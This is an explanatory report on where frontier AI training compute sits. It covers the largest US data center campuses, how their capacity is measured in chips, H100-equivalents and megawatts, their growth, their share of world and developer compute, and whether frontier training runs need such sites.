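# Concentration of Frontier AI Training Compute in a Handful of Campuses

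## What is a frontier training campus, and how is its size measured?

A frontier training campus is a group of neighbouring data center buildings full of specialised chips that companies use to develop the most capable AI models. The largest campuses of late 2026 hold hundreds of thousands of chips each and can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. The five largest are all in the United States. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train models at or near the most capable level. They are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

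When a few sites hold much of an industry's key equipment, losing one matters more, and a government monitoring the industry has fewer sites to watch. Both effects depend on the size of the sites, but the public figures for size are confusing. Reports can describe the same hardware as 110,000 chips, 278,000 "H100-equivalents", or 210, 239 or 335 megawatts (MW), and all of these figures can be correct.

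### Training, experiments and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or improves them. Chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly. Engineers measure a run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, and hardware by the FLOP it can perform per second. Researchers use smaller computations, called experiments, to test an idea before the company commits a large part of its hardware to it. Inference means running a trained model, either to answer customers or to generate text and code for training another model.

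The same chips can do all three jobs, so a company can switch a hall from one to another. Training and inference have also become harder to separate. Training once meant mostly pre-training, the first long pass over a huge body of text. It now also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and the generation of synthetic data, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. In reinforcement learning, the model runs inference to attempt tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

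The term "training campus" is therefore slightly misleading. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, hosts both training and inference, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported when the campus opened. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of the chips in the wider project that includes New Carlisle were doing inference. The size of a campus limits the training run it could host alone, but it is poor evidence of the size of any run that has taken place there.

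### Clusters and campuses

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. "AI chips" here covers Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and "AI compute" is their computing capacity. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, the basic unit is a rack of 72 GPUs that share memory, and a fast network joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs across the site. Microsoft stacked the halls on two storeys to bring the chips closer together and reduce the delay between them.

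Unlike a cluster, which is defined by its wiring, a campus is defined by its location and ownership. The usual definition comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates the capacity of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch defines an AI data center as a building or group of nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings need not share a network, so one campus may hold a single cluster or several. Less commonly, a cluster spans more than one campus.

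### From chips to megawatts

Counting chips is a bad way to compare campuses, because one chip may be several times as fast as another. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard equipment in 2023 and 2024. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

H100e = (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. The formula uses the maximum speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which real jobs do not reach. It also suits training better than inference, for which companies probably prefer even shorter number formats.

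A campus's power figure in megawatts can refer to any of several nested layers. Epoch AI separates the chips alone; the servers, which add ordinary processors, storage and internal connections; all the IT equipment, which adds the switches between servers and the machines that manage them; and the whole facility, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power means the capacity for all the IT equipment, and facility power means the capacity for the whole facility.

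The first block of chips at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee, makes a convenient example because SpaceX disclosed the inputs in its S-1, the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX gave about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets as server power. The rest is multiplication:

- Server power per chip: 210 MW ÷ 110,000 = 1.9 kilowatts.
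- IT power: 210 MW × 1.14, Epoch AI's standard allowance for switches and other equipment = 239 MW.
- Facility power: 239 MW × 1.4 = about 335 MW.
- AI compute: 110,000 × 2.53, the speed of each processor relative to an H100 = 278,000 H100e.

The 1.4 in the third line is Epoch AI's default ratio of peak facility power to IT power. The default is usually 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), because they tend to waste less power on cooling. Readers could also double the chip count by mistake, because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs. Companies that quote GB200 numbers usually mean single GPUs, and the calculation above also counts single GPUs.

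All of these measure capacity. Epoch AI estimates that actual consumption averages 60–80% of capacity because chips are sometimes idle or under maintenance. Company announcements often give higher figures. A "gigawatt campus" (1 gigawatt is 1,000 MW) may mean a gigawatt of facility power, and that gigawatt may be a plan for 2028. Epoch AI warns that its figures, which count IT power already in operation, will look low beside such headlines for the same site.

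### Owner, operator and user

One company may build a campus, a second own its chips and a third train models on them. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the data center developer Crusoe built the halls, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. QTS, another developer, built Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia. Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users. Meta comes closest to doing everything itself. It owns and uses the chips at Prometheus in Ohio, though some of the buildings there belong to QTS and another developer, Vantage.

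A frontier developer therefore does not need to own much hardware. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Rivals can also share a site. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and shares the campus with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers.

These arrangements help show whose models a campus supports, but they are often secret. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect physical analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much of it each user has. Below, "owner" means the owner of the chips.

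### The five largest campuses

The following table ranks campuses by AI compute, using Epoch AI's estimates for late November 2026. H100e per megawatt is the H100e column divided by the megawatt column.

| Campus | State | AI compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW | Chip owner | AI companies using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,184 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
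| Stargate Abilene | Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,237 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 | 789 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | Ohio | 770,000 | 676 | 1,139 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 769,000 | 636 | 1,209 | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (both likely) |

For scale, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

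If the campuses were ranked by power, New Carlisle would move up to second place and Abilene down to third. This is because New Carlisle runs Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than the recent Nvidia GPUs at the other four campuses. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the site's nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips amount to about 300,000 H100e and need 398 MW of IT power. That is 1.33 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.86 for the block of chips at Colossus 2 in the worked example, so Amazon uses about 50% more power for the same peak compute. Power is the more useful measure for assessing demand on the local grid, but compute is a better guide to what models a site could train.

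The lower ranks are unreliable. Epoch AI expects its compute estimate for a record-size site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and the gap between Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta is only about 0.1%. The Prometheus figure also depends on an assumed date. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists the campus at 770,000 H100e only from November 30, when two gas-fired power plants on the site should have reached full operation according to planning documents. Before that date the estimate was 536,000. The rank of Colossus 2 is more certain because its lead of about 45% over Abilene is larger than the usual error in either figure, and SpaceX itself disclosed many of the chip counts.

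### Why Google is missing from the table

Google is one of the largest owners of AI compute, but it is missing from the table partly because each campus is counted separately. It tends to build several medium-sized sites in one region where others build a single huge one. Epoch AI lists Google's sites at New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster, all in central Ohio, as three separate data centers, with 339, 216 and 137 MW of IT power by early 2026. Their combined 692 MW would rank fourth in the table by power, though these figures are most of a year old.

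SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industry, does add such sites together where fast links let them share training work. At the start of the year, *Data Centers 2026* reported that the firm ranked two Google groups highest, one around Omaha and Council Bluffs on the Nebraska-Iowa border and the other around Columbus. New Carlisle ranked fourth. Combined totals can overstate AI capacity, though. SemiAnalysis put the Columbus group at more than a gigawatt but assigned only about 500 MW of that to AI and the rest to ordinary cloud services.

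Epoch AI's campus boundary is partly a convention. Meta's Prometheus counts as one campus, although it consists of weatherproof tents, leased space and conventional halls spread along the full length of a business park. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* treats it as a direct rival of Google's New Albany site across the street, with each aiming for a gigawatt of AI capacity by the end of 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle, conversely, is only one part of Project Rainier, which Albergotti described as spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and a chip count for the project is easy to mistake for a chip count for the campus.

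### How fast the record has grown

In September 2024 the largest known site was Colossus 1, also in Memphis, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has nearly fifteen times as much compute. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the ten or so records between August 2024 and the spring of 2026 and found that the largest single site's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, or doubled about every seven months. Growth has kept to that pace since then. The increase from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100e took just under 27 months, which also works out to one doubling every seven months.

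Power has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the record for IT power doubled about every ten months (90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months), or 2.3-fold a year. Newer chips account for the difference. If compute at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year while power grows 2.3-fold, each megawatt must yield about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before.

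Both rates come from small samples. The power trend is based on six records, and in two of them New Carlisle exceeded its own previous record. When Epoch AI reran the trends with random errors added to the sizes and dates, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year for compute and from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold for power. At the lowest rates, the compute record would double in about ten months and the power record in about 20. Epoch AI notes that random errors in the dates bias these reruns towards slower growth.

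### Which sites may hold the record next

The table gives Epoch AI's projections for the sites already under construction that would set a new record in 2027 or 2028. Only parts of Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin are operating so far.

| Campus | Projected date | AI compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Record it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, expanded | February 2027 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | Compute and power |
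| Goodnight, Texas (Google) | October 2027 | 2,011,000 | 1,006 | Compute |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa (possibly Meta) | November 2027 | 2,251,000 | 1,133 | Compute |
| New Carlisle, expanded | March 2028 | 1,746,000 | 1,925 | Power |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | May 2028 | 4,528,000 | 2,263 | Compute and power |

Goodnight and Cedar Rapids could take the compute record from a campus with 50% more power because they should open with newer chips. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* and *AI data centers updates* both assume that some of these chips will be from Nvidia's Rubin generation. The projections come to about 2,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 at today's Nvidia sites.

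Even so, the list falls short of the trend. Another year of 3.3-fold growth would bring the record to about 4.9 million H100e in late November 2027. The largest site now due by then, described in Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids*, would have less than half of that. The power projections for 2028 are also about half of what doubling every ten months would give. Epoch AI does not conclude that growth is slowing, because changes to a few uncertain dates could close much of the gap.

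Those dates do move, mostly later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) correctly forecast 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026. It also forecast that Fairwater Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027, but Microsoft changed the layout, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives May 2028. The largest delay is at Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected it to take the compute record in January 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in late November, forecasts 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2028, too few to pass Fairwater Wisconsin, and 5.2 million a year later. Three of Hyperion's nine main buildings already looked complete from above in September 2026, and the new dates are when the local utility expects its gas turbines to start.

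## How much of the world's AI compute sits at the largest campuses?

The five largest campuses together hold about 4.85 million H100e, roughly an eighth of the AI compute operating worldwide in late November 2026. Their share of the compute used by the leading developers is larger, probably between a quarter and a third. The share varies widely between individual developers. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had almost nine-tenths of its compute in Memphis, while Google had spread its chips over so many sites that none held a large share. A quoted "share of AI compute at the largest campuses" could therefore refer to the world's compute, the leading developers' compute, or a single developer's.

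### The share of all AI compute

The world total is harder to establish than the campus total. Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales, because chip companies report revenue every quarter while data center owners rarely say how many chips they run. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold about 20 million H100e, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). The campuses' true share is about 12%, half of what dividing their 4.85 million H100e by 20 million gives, because the campus figures are eleven months newer than the sales figure and the world's stock of chips more than doubled in those months.

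The growth of sales allows a rough update. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped about 4.5 million H100e, adding up the figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be:

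- January to March: 5.7 million H100e
- April to June: 7.1 million
- July to September: 9.0 million
- October and November: 7.5 million (two-thirds of a quarter)

These come to 29.3 million, which brings total sales to about 49 million H100e by the end of November.

Some of those chips were not running yet. A sale is counted when the chip company delivers the hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the chips must then reach a data center and be installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI assumes by default that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, so the compute running at the end of November would equal everything sold by the end of August.

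| Lag between sale and operation | World compute operating, late November 2026 | Share at the five largest campuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 million H100e | 10% |
| One quarter | 39 million H100e | 12.5% |
| Two quarters | 30 million H100e | 16% |

The middle row is the best single estimate, and a different growth figure gives nearly the same result. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that, with a one-quarter lag, 16 million H100e of compute was operating at the end of 2025. Eleven months of growth at Li's rate would raise that to 38 million.

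Real sales are less smooth than this. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. That about matches 2.5-fold annual growth from Google's figure for late 2025, but it is double what Broadcom shipped the previous quarter. Epoch AI also sees some signs that overall growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If growth has slowed, the world total is lower than the one in the table and the campuses' share is higher.

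Electric power provides a second estimate of this share. The five largest campuses have 4.4 GW of IT power, or 28% of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its tracked sites held 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Multiplying 28% by 46% gives an estimate that the five campuses hold 13% of the world's AI compute, or 12% using Epoch AI's September estimate of 44%.

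This calculation multiplies a share of power by a share of compute, so it is inaccurate if compute per megawatt varies between sites, as it probably does. The five largest campuses average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt, and many smaller sites run older chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's whole fleet averaged 865 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025. If the other 94 tracked sites still average that much, the five campuses hold 33% of the tracked compute and 15% of the world's.

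The September version also pairs an old coverage estimate with new power figures, though this matters little because coverage has hardly changed since. A bigger limitation is that the two methods are not independent. Epoch AI calculates its coverage by dividing the compute at tracked sites by a world total based on chip sales, so an error in the sales data would distort both results in the same direction.

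### The share of frontier developers' compute

Much of the world's AI compute is used for things other than frontier models. Meta and Google use a great deal of it to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Cloud companies rent it to other customers, and smaller developers use it to train and run their own models.

In May 2026 Josh You estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. The evidence behind this varies a lot from company to company:

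- OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 GW of capacity. You converted this into about 1.7 million H100e from the specifications of the Nvidia chips on sale at the time.
- For Anthropic the main source is an internal OpenAI memo, which put its competitor at 1.4 GW.
- SpaceXAI's compute is mostly at its two Memphis campuses, which are well documented.
- For Google and Meta, You started from the chips that the parent company owns and guessed that its AI lab uses about half of them.

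Epoch AI has since built fuller models of all five. The OpenAI estimate looks reliable because two separate calculations give similar results, 1.64 million H100e from its reported spending on cloud computing and 1.74 million from its power disclosure. The next table shows the results from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each median by the 16 million H100e operating worldwide, assuming a lag of one quarter.

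| Developer | AI compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% confidence interval | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

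The five developers' share depends on the assumed lag. If chips took two quarters to come into operation, only about 12 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and the share would be 51%. That figure is somewhat too high, because a longer lag would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. It is therefore safe to say the share was less than half with a one-quarter lag, but borderline with a two-quarter lag.

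Which compute to count in the numerator is also debatable. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and by You's estimate, counting all of this compute could add up to about five percentage points. The table also leaves out Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only the largest American developers, which Epoch AI believes had the most compute.

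The five developers' share has probably risen since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and each dollar buys more compute every year. You expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute over the year. If they did so while the world total grew 2.6-fold, their combined share would have risen from 18% to 28%. If the other three kept pace with the world total, they would still hold 20%, bringing the five to 48%.

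Frontier developers probably use between 38% and 48% of the world's compute. If the five largest campuses hold 12.5% of the world's compute and frontier developers use all of the campuses' capacity, the campuses supply between 26% and 33% of frontier compute. The true share may be a little lower, since Microsoft probably uses part of Fairwater Atlanta itself and Meta could run its advertising systems at Prometheus.

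If OpenAI and Anthropic start with a joint 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the world each year, they would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Frontier compute would then be nearly the same as all AI compute, and the two shares calculated above would converge.

### How much each developer depends on one place

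SpaceXAI is the most concentrated of the five. According to Epoch AI's documentation, at the end of 2025 it had 554,000 H100e at its two Memphis campuses, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, out of a total of 635,000 (slightly more than the table shows). Memphis held 87% of the company's compute, but the two campuses were almost exactly the same size, so neither held more than half of the total.

Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e at New Carlisle, or 40% of its estimated 1.19 million. That total is uncertain, so the share could be between 27% and 56%. A second Amazon campus, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably served Anthropic too. If Anthropic used all of that capacity, the two sites supplied 56% of its compute.

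Google, at the other extreme, had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, more than any developer in the table was using. None of its sites is among today's five largest, so its largest tracked site has less than the 769,000 H100e at Fairwater Atlanta. If Google's operating fleet has grown as fast as the world's, it now has about 8 million H100e, and no tracked site holds more than about 9% of that.

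OpenAI falls in between. If its compute has tripled or quadrupled since the end of 2025, it now has 5.2–7.0 million H100e, and Stargate Abilene supplies 15–20% of it. Including all of Fairwater Atlanta would raise this to 26–34%, but OpenAI probably shares that campus with Microsoft.

A campus can grow quickly while its share of a company's total compute shrinks. New Carlisle grew by about 75% in eleven months, from 470,000 to 818,000 H100e. If Anthropic's total compute tripled or quadrupled over the same period, New Carlisle's share of it fell from about 40% to between 17% and 23%.

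### Has concentration increased since 2025?

Epoch AI's database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites holding 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI described as about 15% of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then. The database now covers 46% of the world's compute, but this threefold rise within 13 months does not necessarily mean that concentration tripled.

Most of the increase comes from adding sites to the database. In July 2026, it had just over 60 sites and covered about 27% of deployed compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By mid-September, it had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

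New construction cannot fully explain the jump in coverage from 27% to 44%. With a one-quarter lag, the world had about 28 million H100e in operation at the end of July and 32 million in mid-September, an increase of less than 4 million. Compute at tracked sites had to rise by about 6 million H100e to produce that jump, so at least a third of the rise must have come from sites that were already running when Epoch AI added them. Epoch AI also accepts smaller sites outside the United States than inside it, to make the database more geographically balanced, so a growing number of entries are not giant campuses.

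Coverage also says nothing by itself about how much the largest sites hold. A fairer comparison keeps the number of sites fixed. The simplest version takes one very large site at each date and divides it by all the compute sold up to then:

| Date | Site | AI compute (H100e) | World total sold (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Colossus 1 | 167,000 | 6.7 million | 2.5% |
| End of 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 20 million | 2.4% |
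| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 49 million | 3.0% |

The 2024 total follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and the 2026 total is the projection above. New Carlisle may not have been the largest site at the end of 2025, so the true share for that date could be a little higher. The share has stayed between about 2% and 3% while the sites grew almost ninefold. The giant campuses have therefore roughly kept pace with the rest of the industry, perhaps gaining slightly over the past year.

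### Concentration by owner

Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. It is the largest owner but has no campus in the top five. SpaceXAI has the largest campus but owns only a few percent of the world's compute.

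No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI infers the shares. Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers, and financial analysts estimate each company's portion. Epoch AI combines these figures with the companies' capital spending and concludes that the five hyperscalers accounted for somewhat more than 55% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Their overall share is higher because Epoch AI also assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon.

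Epoch AI first reported that the five companies controlled about two-thirds of the total, and has revised that share once. According to its *Changelog*, it found in April 2026 that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Removing the duplicates would raise a two-thirds share to about 70%, which accounts for most of the change.

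The share may not keep rising. Nvidia said that hyperscalers made up slightly more than half of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and that revenue from other customers was growing faster. Anthropic, which has rented almost all of its compute until now, planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

### How a rental contract changes the picture

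Ownership data credits a rented chip to its owner, while usage data credits it to the company renting it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location doesn't always show who uses it either, because many systems are available remotely through the cloud. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 for its own work before SpaceX acquired the company, and probably used all of it until the spring of 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent the entire campus, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with part of Colossus 2. It pays $1.25 billion a month.

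The effect is easiest to see by applying the Colossus 1 rental to the figures for the end of 2025 and leaving everything else unchanged:

| Measure | Before the rental | After the rental |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of world compute | 7% | 9% |
| SpaceXAI's share of world compute | 4% | 2% |
| New Carlisle's share of Anthropic's compute | 40% | 32% |
| Memphis's share of SpaceXAI's compute | 87% | 77% |
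| Colossus 1's share of world compute | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Anthropic came to depend less on compute in Indiana and began to depend on compute in Memphis, though no chips moved or changed owner. In a similar deal, Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, about as much compute as all of Colossus 1, from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026.

Contracts like these can make older data misleading. Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in the entries for September 2024 and February 2025, more than a year before the rental began. The list evidently shows the current user next to the historical size, so using it to work out which company had the most compute in 2024 would give the wrong answer.

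### How far off could the estimates be?

The campus total is more reliable than the world total. Epoch AI's estimate for any one site could be off by a factor of 1.3 or more, but errors at five sites should partly cancel out. Choices about what to count have little effect on the five campuses' share of world compute, which is 12.5%. The share would fall to 11.9% with the lower figure for Prometheus from before November 30, and rise to 13.2% if Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 were treated as one site because they are in the same city.

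The world total is much less certain. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and Epoch AI has made large revisions in the past. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36%. In March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The total also omits some companies' chips, such as the ones Meta designs for itself, and includes chips that have gone out of service. These errors partly offset each other, and both are probably small, because recent purchases make up most of the stock.

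Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, which is a useful measure of the combined uncertainty. Repeating the power calculation with the ends of that interval puts the five largest campuses' share between 8% and 22%. Varying the lags and growth rates gives a narrower range of 10% to 17%.

In late 2026, the five largest campuses probably hold between a tenth and a sixth of the world's AI compute, most likely about an eighth. The share could be as low as 8% or as high as 22%, but only if the sales data contain large errors.

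## Does training a frontier model require one of these campuses?

Most of today's frontier models do not need one of these campuses, according to public evidence that comes mostly from Anthropic. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would occupy about 2% of Colossus 2 for three months. But a run needs its chips close together. In three months, fewer than ten places could host a run ten times larger, and no single campus could host one a hundred times larger.

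### Why the chips in a run sit close together

Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 2 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training must also store a correction for every parameter and other working values, so one copy of the model takes up at least 200 H100s.

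Each of those 200 chips computes part of each layer's output, and none can start on the next layer until the group has combined the parts. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, every batch of text requires 400 exchanges. These are almost instant inside a rack, but a signal takes about five milliseconds to cross 1,000 km of optical fibre, so splitting one copy of the model between two cities that far apart would add about two seconds of waiting to every batch.

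A run also uses many copies of the model, each training on different text. After every step, the copies average their corrections so that they stay identical. If a step covers 50 million tokens, the whole run takes about 330,000 steps, and 32,000 H100s need about 23 seconds for each. To average the corrections, each chip sends about 20 gigabytes to its counterparts in other copies. Over a dedicated connection of 400 gigabits per second, that takes 0.4 seconds, or less than 2% of the step.

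Suppose half of the copies of the model are in another city, connected by a line that carries one terabit per second. Each site has to send the other 2 terabytes of corrections at every step, which takes 16 seconds. If the chips wait for the data, they sit idle about 40% of the time. Engineers can reduce this idle time by leasing faster lines or averaging less often, but they don't need to do either on a single campus.

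Distance also makes delays harder to contain. One slow or broken chip delays the group of chips it works with, and that group then delays every other copy of the model at the next averaging step. These are all reasons to keep a training run at one site, but that site only needs enough capacity for the run.

### What size of run fills a campus?

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieves (utilisation) and the time available:

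Chips needed = run size ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s. The table shows the same calculation for larger runs and compares the results with the 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

| Run size (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of Colossus 2 | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
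|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 2% | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 22% | 20 days |
| 10²⁸ | 3,200,000 | 218% | 196 days |

The first row describes a fairly ordinary data center. With the newer type of chips used at Colossus 2, it would need about 12,700 processors in fewer than 180 racks and about 28 MW of IT power. In the spring of 2026, even the smallest operating site on Epoch AI's list, at Sines in Portugal, had about 32,000 H100e.

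A developer that wants to train at one site and finish in three months needs a very large campus once the training run reaches around 10²⁷ FLOP. The five largest campuses are large enough, and so is the part of Fairwater Wisconsin that is already running. Epoch AI expected Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi and DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia to be large enough by October 2026. Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000 H100 equivalents in May and would need 93 days for the same run.

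The number of sites that could complete a run falls quickly above that size. In 90 days, Fairwater Atlanta could complete at most 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and Colossus 2 at most 4.6 × 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need the three largest campuses together, and each has a different owner. Epoch AI now projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will be the first campus able to do it alone, in May 2028. In mid-2026 it expected QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to reach the necessary size a few months before that, but it has since lowered its figure for Cedar Rapids and pushed back its date for Hyperion.

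The 40% utilisation assumed in these figures may be generous. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15–35% for pre-training when they estimated training costs at two Chinese companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, though on a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 20%, all the chip counts in the table double, and a 10²⁷ run takes up almost half of Colossus 2. Using 8-bit numbers has the opposite effect, because an H100 processes them about twice as fast.

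The two days in the first row are a theoretical minimum. To finish the hypothetical run that quickly, the campus would have to complete each of the 330,000 steps in about half a second, and averaging the corrections alone takes 0.4 seconds. Engineers could use fewer, larger steps, but beyond some point larger steps improve the model little more than smaller ones. Adding chips therefore saves less and less time.

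### How large are real runs?

In 2024 a frontier run could fill one of the world's largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the low estimate of 40,000 chips is two-fifths of the hardware at Colossus 1, the largest known site in September 2024. The estimated range of chips would be 3–7% of Colossus 2.

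Publicly known training runs have grown much less than the campuses since then. The final run for GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expected larger runs to return once OpenAI had learned to scale up the later stages of training. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

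The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on December 4, 2026. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to an account of the post in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026).

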